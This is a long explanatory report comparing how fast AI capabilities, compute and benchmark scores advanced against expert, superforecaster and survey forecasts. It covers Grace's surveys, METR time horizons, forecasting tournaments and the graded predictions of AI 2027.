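# The pace of progress in AI software, algorithms, processors and memory compared with earlier expectations

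## What would show that AI has advanced faster than expected?

Anita Nilsson, who directed the Office of Nuclear Security at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 2002 to 2011, wrote that software, algorithms, processors and memory capacity had evolved faster "than originally expected", and that this would most likely continue (Nilsson, 2025). The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation, published her paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*, in April 2025. It covers artificial intelligence (AI) and the security of nuclear plants and materials. Nilsson didn't name a forecast, give a measurement or say when the original expectations were formed.

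The sentence still matters to her argument, because two of the points that follow it depend on how fast AI is moving. Directly after it, she considers whether a drone or other unmanned vehicle could pass several checkpoints and reach a vital area of a nuclear facility. The task seems overwhelming to her, but she wants it evaluated closely. Later she doubts whether states should try to revise the nuclear security conventions, partly because AI would advance during the years a revision would take.

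*Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a primer that Nilsson cites, describes a "breathtaking pace of progress". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for governments by more than 100 experts, concluded that capabilities were improving "faster than many experts anticipated". Like Nilsson's statement, the report's compares progress with expectations, while Bajema's describes only its speed. Speed alone doesn't show whether progress exceeded expectations, because forecasters may have predicted rapid progress or none at all.

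### The four parts of the claim

Most leading AI systems are built on a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") arranged in layers. Developers first gather text, images and other data. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples. Each time its output is wrong, a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the network with selected examples and with rewards for good answers.

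After that, people can use the model, a stage engineers call inference. The processors combine the request, encoded as numbers, with the weights layer by layer, and the model produces its answer piece by piece. Many recent systems also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more computing for each request but gives better results, especially in mathematics and programming.

Nilsson does not define her four parts, but each has a natural place in this process:

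- **Software** is what the finished AI systems can do.
- **Algorithms** are the methods that produce those abilities. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model needs less computing to reach the same performance.
- **Processors** do the arithmetic. Training compute is the number of operations that go into training a model, and for the largest models it has probably passed 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros.
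- **Memory** holds the weights and the data and supplies them to the processors. Nilsson writes of memory capacity, which is how much a system can hold. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read or write each second, is a separate quantity, and a fast processor with too little of it stands idle.

Evidence of faster progress in these four areas overlaps, because better algorithms, processors and memory all improve what software can do. A surprise in one of them therefore tends to show up again as a surprise in software. A developer can also double its available computing by buying twice as many chips, even if no chip has improved. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reported in November 2026 that the chip company Broadcom's shipments of one type of AI processor had doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of that year, while the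 number of chips had risen by about 65%. This implies that the average chip was only about 1.2 times as powerful. Anyone who says that processors have improved faster than expected needs to specify whether they mean total computing power, the number of chips or the power of each chip.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test of "faster than expected" needs a forecast with a date on it, a quantity defined well enough to measure, a stated probability or range, and an outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains a forecast with the first three. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath correctly by 2027, and 75% by 2030. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI systems so as to compare them over time. (What a benchmark score says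 about useful work is a matter of dispute.)

A forecast is hard to judge without a stated probability. If a forecaster gives a range and a one-in-five chance that the outcome will land above it, one such miss is only weak evidence that AI has advanced faster than expected. Many such misses would be stronger evidence. If ten independent forecasts each carried that one-in-five chance, five or more outcomes would land above their ranges only about 3% of the time. Forecasts about AI are far from independent, though, since one breakthrough can make a dozen of them wrong at once. It also matters who chooses the forecasts, because someone looking for predictions that AI has overtaken will find some, whatever the overall record.

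One common measure of what AI systems can do is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human working time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length reflects how long the tasks take humans, and the AI system itself usually works several times faster.

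Even this definition can be misunderstood, because the 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In late 2025 the best systems managed tasks of just over two hours at 50% success, but only 25-minute tasks at 80%. A forecast that AI will "do two-hour tasks by 2026" therefore can't be tested unless it includes the success rate and the kind of task.

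A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, meets the first three conditions and shows how the fourth can go wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits a prediction dated 14 January 2026. At that time the longest measured 50% time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, which she thought as likely to be too low as too high. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40.

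In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low and raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. This is called saturation, when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Cotra's median is above that limit, so her forecast could be badly wrong and METR could not use those tasks to measure by how much.

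### Doubling times

Many of the quantities in this field grow by a roughly constant percentage, which makes the doubling time the handiest way to describe them. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by

factor = 2^(T/d)

People often quote growth per year instead of a doubling time. If d is the doubling time in months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which gives d = 12 × log 2 / log 2.5, or about nine months. In 2023 the growth was roughly sixfold a year, a doubling time of about four and a half months. Growth has therefore slowed, but whether it beat expectations depends on what people had forecast.

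| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 24 months | about 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 32-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 2.5-fold | 9 months | about 100-fold | about 9,500-fold |
| 5-fold | 5 months | about 3,100-fold | about 10 million-fold |

With growth this fast, the starting date matters as much as the end date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two figures, in different places, for how much training compute could grow by 2030: 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth a year would produce the first figure in three years and the second in five.

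Steady doubling also looks like a sudden leap on an ordinary chart. Suppose a quantity doubles every nine months and its line ends 16 centimetres above the axis. The line was at 8 centimetres nine months before the end, at 1 centimetre three years before, and at about half a millimetre six years before, which is hard to tell from zero. Half of the whole rise falls in the last nine months, even though the growth rate never changed. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, the line is straight. Forecasts that keep adding the latest increase soon fall far behind. If a quantity has just gone from 4 to 8, adding 4 four more times gives 24, while doubling it four more times gives 128.

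### Wrong about the level, the date or the rate

A forecast can be wrong about a level (how high a quantity stands on a given day), a date (when it reaches a given level) or a rate (how fast it grows). The same miss can look large or small depending on which of these a writer reports. With steady growth, the date error is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between forecast and outcome. For example, if the true figure at the end of 2026 is 100 hours, Cotra's median of 24 hours will be too low by a factor of about four. That is about two doublings, or a date error of roughly nine to thirteen months. Both descriptions would be accurate, though "four times too low" sounds much worse than "about a year too late".

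The spread between nine and thirteen months comes from uncertainty about how fast the time horizon is growing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks had given 165 days for the period since 2023. A time horizon of five hours in mid-January 2026 would reach about 17 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every 196 days, and about 32 hours if it doubled every 131 days. Cotra chose a value in between because she could not tell whether the recent speed-up was real.

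An error in the rate is the most serious of these for anyone who plans far ahead, because it compounds. A forecaster who has the right rate but starts from half the true level stays too low by a factor of two for as long as the trend lasts. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of 196 days when it is actually 131 is too low by a factor of 1.9 after one year and almost 7 after three.

### Sensitive sites and the expectations built into them

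A sensitive site is a place where theft, sabotage or intrusion could cause grave harm, such as a nuclear plant. Its security is based on a kind of forecast called the design basis threat, the official description of the attackers the site must be able to defeat. The IAEA guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) defines it by the "attributes and characteristics" of insiders and outsiders who might attempt theft or sabotage. Its model form has entries for the number of attackers, their weapons and tools, whether they come by road or by air, and what software they can use or write. States revise these descriptions from time to time.

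Each entry is an assumption about what an attacker will be able to do, and AI could make some of those assumptions too low. How far they fall short depends on how much attackers' abilities exceed what planners allowed for. Rapid progress in AI may therefore be less of a problem for a site whose planners expected it than a modest advance would be for a site whose planners expected none.

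## Did AI beat the forecasts made before 2025?

The longest record of what AI researchers expected comes from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Grace surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, using nearly the same questions each time. Progress roughly matched the 2016 forecasts and was well ahead of the 2022 ones. Professional forecasters in 2021 and 2022 also expected slower progress on most AI benchmarks than actually occurred. Almost everyone's forecasts for mathematics were off by decades.

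Grace writes individually to people who have recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, to avoid attracting only people with strong views, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She received 352 replies in 2016 (21% of those she contacted) and 738 in 2022 (17%). In 2023 she widened the pool from two publication venues to six and received 2,778 (15%). Researchers who took their first degree in Asia reply less often than others and expect human-level machines sooner, so the published dates may be slightly too late. Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates.

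Each respondent supplies three points for a milestone. Half of them name the years by which it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the other half give its chances at three fixed future dates. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, they then fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's chance that AI reaches the milestone within t years, and so on up to respondent n, the group's curve is

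F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Strictly speaking, this differs from a median forecast, which is the middle answer in a group, but most writers call it the median anyway.

The surveys count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year, even if none chooses to. A working system therefore proves that a milestone has been reached, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it has not, since laboratories may not have tried to build it.

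### The 2016 survey

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 article for the magazine Asterisk, the writer Scott Alexander compared the answers to the 2016 survey with what had happened since. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. He counted six errors in each direction and concluded that the researchers had been neither too hopeful nor too cautious overall.

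His table shows how the count comes out even. The respondents had put eleven of the 32 milestones at 2023 or earlier, and AI had reached five of those, including poker at the level of the World Series (forecast for 2019, reached in 2019) and a good high-school history essay (2023 for both). The other three of the five came up to a year late. Six were overdue:

- translating as well as a fluent amateur
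- handling telephone banking
- beating the best StarCraft players
- beating the best players of Angry Birds, a video game about catapults
- beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice
- folding laundry

By contrast, AI reached six milestones in 2021 or 2022 that the respondents had expected in 2026. These included writing simple Python programs, transcribing accented speech in a noisy room and answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert.

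Most of the overdue milestones involve games or physical work, and most of the early ones involve language or code. The forecasts can therefore look accurate overall even if they were too slow for one kind of ability and too fast for another. A laboratory with enough money and interest might have been able to build an Angry Birds champion by 2020. If so, that forecast was right under the generous definition, although Alexander marked it wrong in his table. He also had to judge when AI first reached many of the milestones, and he called the exercise "hard and subjective".

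Even so, the 2016 respondents did well. They gave 90% ranges as well as central dates, and by Alexander's count only Angry Birds fell outside its range. As of 2023, the survey offered little evidence that AI had progressed faster than expected in 2016.

### The 2022 survey and the 13-year shift

Grace repeated the survey between June and August 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents. This time, by Alexander's count, AI reached nine milestones earlier than forecast and none on time or late. Eight of the nine fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges.

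AI had already reached three of those nine milestones by the time of the 2022 survey. An AI system beat leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected this in 2027. They expected AI to manage simple Python programming and to sort unfamiliar images into groups in 2025, but it had done both in 2021. Grace had kept these questions so that the surveys would match, and some respondents may have assumed that the questions covered only things that hadn't happened yet.

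That excuse does not apply to the other five milestones. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months after the survey closed, met all five. The respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. Because a single product accounts for five of the nine milestones, the errors overlap heavily and are weaker evidence than nine separate surprises would be.

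By the next survey, in October 2023, the respondents had seen ChatGPT. The date they forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Grace defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". She asked separately when machines could take over every occupation.

| Survey | Replies | 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
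|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the six years before that, the first of these dates had moved by only one year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that also produced a date of 2060. The biological anchors model of 2020, which compares the computing needed for AI with that of the brain, gave a median of 2052. The wider pool of respondents doesn't explain the later shift, since researchers from the four added venues gave similar answers to those from the original two. As far as Grace and colleagues could test, chance doesn't explain it either. Among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, a difference that large would arise by chance about once in 10,000 surveys.

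It is less clear how firmly anyone held these dates. In 2023, respondents who named a year put a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The table's two columns of dates describe nearly the same event, yet they are 75 years apart in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. When researchers who took the 2016 survey answered again in 2019, their combined date moved later rather than earlier, from 2062 to 2076.

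The 13-year shift shows that a year of rapid progress surprised AI researchers. It does not show that AI has beaten the 2060 forecast or that 2047 is a better one, because neither date has arrived. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less between the two surveys. Of the 32 milestones, 21 moved closer and 11 moved further away, and the average change was one year.

### Forecasting contests

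Researchers who publish on machine learning have no special training in prediction. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for a contest in which trained forecasters predicted AI performance on four benchmarks. Two of these were MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics.

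When the forecasts were made, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. The forecasters' median for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). That was far outside their 90% range and close to the level they had expected for 2025, so it came about three years early, even though they were forecasting less than one year ahead. On MMLU, their median was 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. Two of the four benchmark results fell outside the 90% ranges. Progress was slower than expected on one benchmark, which measures whether image classifiers withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

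In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on world events. Participants answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had known answers.

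Four of these were about AI benchmarks or contests. QuALITY tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
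|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance. The outcomes were linked, because the same advances in language models raised all four results. Multiplying the probabilities as if the outcomes were independent gives the experts about a 1 in 500 chance of seeing all four and the superforecasters about 3 in 100,000, so the true joint probabilities must have been much higher. The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so people who followed AI closely were less wrong.

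The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that a general habit of doubting new technology does not explain these misses. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50; the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

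Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Members of the public did far worse, and a typical one would have scored around the third percentile of the tournament's participants. Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate than individual answers, but it did not beat the trend rule. There is weak evidence that it did slightly better than the no-change rule.

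This is only partly a lesson about AI, though it is often told as one. The institute attributes the rules' success to the mix of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, since scores rose far. Extending the trend would have been less wrong than assuming no progress, but the overall result doesn't show whether it would have predicted a gold medal in 2025.

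### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In 2016, respondents to Grace's survey expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, in 2051. They didn't expect AI to routinely prove theorems fit for top journals until 2066, the latest date for any milestone on the list. By 2022, those dates had moved earlier, to 2027 and 2037, the two largest changes among the 32 milestones.

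In 2023, Grace added a harder question, which asks when AI could take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing so by about 2050, 27 years away, according to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024). The forecast was no earlier after another year of progress in AI. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences put the date at about 2054, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

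AI beat the pre-2025 forecasts in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Brune and van Erven (2026), in *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands*, a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, write that 2026 will probably be remembered as "the year in which mathematics changed" because of these results.

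They describe the problems as resolved "with substantial help from AI systems", a weaker condition than Grace's "without more input from humans". OpenAI came closer to meeting Grace's condition on 6 October, when it published solutions or partial progress on several hundred open problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A model working from one prompt gets very little human input beyond the choice of problem.

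Mathematicians' first reactions suggest that few had expected the results. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had regarded one of the October results, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems and was "stunned". These comments were collected within days from people who chose to write in, so they show how some specialists felt, not what the profession had forecast.

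An error of 28 years sounds enormous, but a forecast with a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early result. Suppose the respondents thought the breakthrough equally likely to come in any year, given that it hadn't come before. With a median wait of m years, the chance that it comes within t years is then

P = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

This rule comes close to the averaged curves for Grace's two broadest questions. In 2023 the median predicted wait for machines to outperform people at every task was 24 years, for which the rule gives an 11% chance within four years, and the respondents' curve gave 10%. For machines doing every job, the median was 93 years, and both the rule and the curve give about 10% within 14 years. The 2022 answers on outperforming people at every task fit slightly less well, at 12% by the rule and 10% by the curve. For the mathematics question, the median was about 30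 years and the Navier–Stokes result came after 21 months, so the rule gives about 4%. The researchers had therefore considered such a result very unlikely, about as unlikely as the forecasters of 2022 had considered an Olympiad gold by 2025.

People who studied AI forecasts for a living did little better. Todd, who joined an expert forecasting panel in August 2025, put a 7% chance on AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who expected it much sooner. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

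Some expectations had no date. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving Millennium Prize problems would be a warning sign, and "the time to panic". Nobody can score that expectation for accuracy, but it shows that computer scientists once placed such proofs near the end of AI's development, when systems would also be powerful enough to be dangerous.

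The older milestone about theorems is even harder to settle. Grace's full wording requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously", and to come up with them too. AI solved the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems, but people had posed them decades or more earlier. The 2023 respondents assumed that AI would learn to do ordinary mathematical research before it solved a famous open problem. They expected the theorem milestone in about 2045 and the solution five years later.

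## Have forecasts made since 2025 been closer?

Forecasts made since 2025 have been closer on benchmarks, at least when the forecasters already expected AI to advance quickly. One such group, surveyed around the start of 2025, came close to most of the scores that AI systems reached by the end of that year. A broader panel of experts and superforecasters again underestimated progress. Forecasters of nearly every kind underestimated AI companies' revenue. The scenario AI 2027 overestimated the pace of progress on most measures, but it too underestimated revenue.

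### A survey of people who follow AI closely

In December 2024, AI Digest began inviting people to forecast eleven outcomes for the end of 2025. It found most of its 421 respondents through its monthly AI newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the answers, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, though four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, 17 years before the date Grace's respondents gave in 2023. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

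Five of the questions were about the benchmarks RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath. RE-Bench has open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems in Python software. Cybench takes its tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. Four more questions were about how likely OpenAI was to raise its official ratings of the risks from its own models, and the last two were about revenue and public concern.

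| Question | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% | too high |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Cybersecurity risk rises to medium | low | 60% chance | rose | on the right side |
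| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk rises to high | medium | 30% chance | rose | too low |
| Model autonomy risk rises to medium | low | 65% chance | rose | on the right side |
| Persuasion risk rises to high | medium | 40% chance | OpenAI dropped the category | not scored |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
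| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | about 0.6% | too high |

The forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest missed the score on MATH by 38 percentage points in less than a year, whereas the largest benchmark miss here was 20 points. Respondents could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the result, and a little over a third did so on each benchmark. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of those ranges contained the result, almost exactly the intended 80%, but only 58% of the ranges for revenue did.

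The survey's accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to 24%. AI Digest noted in *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* that this was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that this earlier group's forecasts were about 30 points too low and later forecasts were about 10 points too high. The two errors partly offset each other in the overall median of 40%.

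Some of the other results are less exact than they look. The maintainers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. The Cybench result comes from a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks.

People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were no better at forecasting the benchmarks than people who expected it later, so a good score on one-year questions is little evidence of who is right over ten years. Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey overall, yet she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

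The respondents did worse on the risk ratings. Their probabilities implied that one or two of the three scored ratings would rise, and all three did. OpenAI rates its own models, so the outcomes depend on the company's caution as well as the models' abilities. The respondents' clearest error concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model could be rated "high" if it helped people with only basic training create such a threat, and many respondents doubted this would happen. Epoch AI attributes the error to biology, not the other three kinds of weapon.

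Biologists had made a similar mistake. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that most of the biology experts it questioned did not expect AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems until around 2030. A model had already done so. The experts had misjudged existing models as well as future progress, and they could have corrected part of that error by testing those models.

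### The expert panel

In summer 2025 the institute began a larger exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is to run for three years. Each month it puts questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry, according to the panel's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A group of 264 experts and superforecasters took part in both the first wave of questions and the eighth, in spring 2026.

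Some of the panel's long-range questions are about what most panellists will one day believe. After readers found an error in how the institute had framed one of these questions, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The benchmark questions don't have this difficulty because published scores settle them.

The panel's experts forecast that AI would solve 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Just under a quarter of them expected AI to saturate the whole benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast an overall score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI systems had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

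An overall score of 94% means that AI also reached the level the experts had forecast for 2030 on the easier problems, about four years early. Roughly a quarter of FrontierMath is at undergraduate level. Even if every wrong answer were in that quarter, a system that scored 94% overall would have solved 19 of every 25 undergraduate-level problems, or 76%.

An AI model reached the panel's 2030 forecast for difficult programming problems within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast scores on the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competition programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, the institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

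That result is less dramatic when counted in problems, because the section had only 15, as a reader of the institute's report pointed out. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so a few lucky solutions could prove it wrong. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of the 15 problems.

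Both the experts and the superforecasters also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, which was still compatible with the result, even though the panel's median forecast was far too low.

### Forecasts of the time horizon

In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

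With 237 days left in the year, the 80% time horizon was already above the public's forecast and less than half an hour below the other two. One more doubling would bring it to more than six hours. METR has estimated the doubling time for the 50% time horizon at 131 and 196 days, and it has found that the two time horizons grow at similar rates. Todd had forecast about six hours, with a range of five to nine.

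The groups differed much more over when the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours, a full working day. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, the reverse of the pattern in the 2022 tournament.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, partly because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On Planned Obsolescence, she also cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. She thought such work would take a person weeks or months. However, these jobs were unusually well specified, and METR's tasks leave more for the system to work out.

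METR's estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end is barely above the 4 hours 49 minutes METR had measured for the previous model, and the high end is above the 40 hours at the top of Cotra's January range. The interval spans about 3.6 doublings, which would take 16 months at METR's faster rate and almost two years at its slower rate. The result was therefore consistent with anything from almost no improvement since January to more than a year's worth.

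How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR found that errors in the human working times probably make the best systems' 50% time horizons look too long. One correction would cut them by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a cut of 60% or no cut at all. A 30% cut would reduce Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to about eight. The same errors probably make 80% time horizons look too short, by perhaps 20%, so the panel may have been further behind than it seemed.

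Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. He found that tasks that take a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold. Cotra's figures are all above this easier range, but a doubling time estimated over years in which AI systems passed through it may overstate the pace of their progress.

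METR published new evidence on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and still found exponential growth in some abilities, with weaker performance on tasks that call for judgement. The new tasks make longer time horizons easier to measure, but any final score for Cotra's forecast will depend partly on tasks that METR was not using when she made it, a complication she had expected.

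### How AI 2027 did

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI companies might automate programming, then automate AI research, and then build AI far more capable than people. The scenario, published in April 2025, included many numbers that readers could check later. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people generally, but their median dates were somewhat later, as is normal when a development could come many years late but only a few years early. So if events had followed their medians exactly, the scenario would still have turned out too fast.

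Early in 2026 the authors' organisation graded the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity it estimated a pace, with 100% meaning that reality had kept up with the scenario. In terms of time, the idea is

pace = time the scenario took to reach a level / time reality took to reach it

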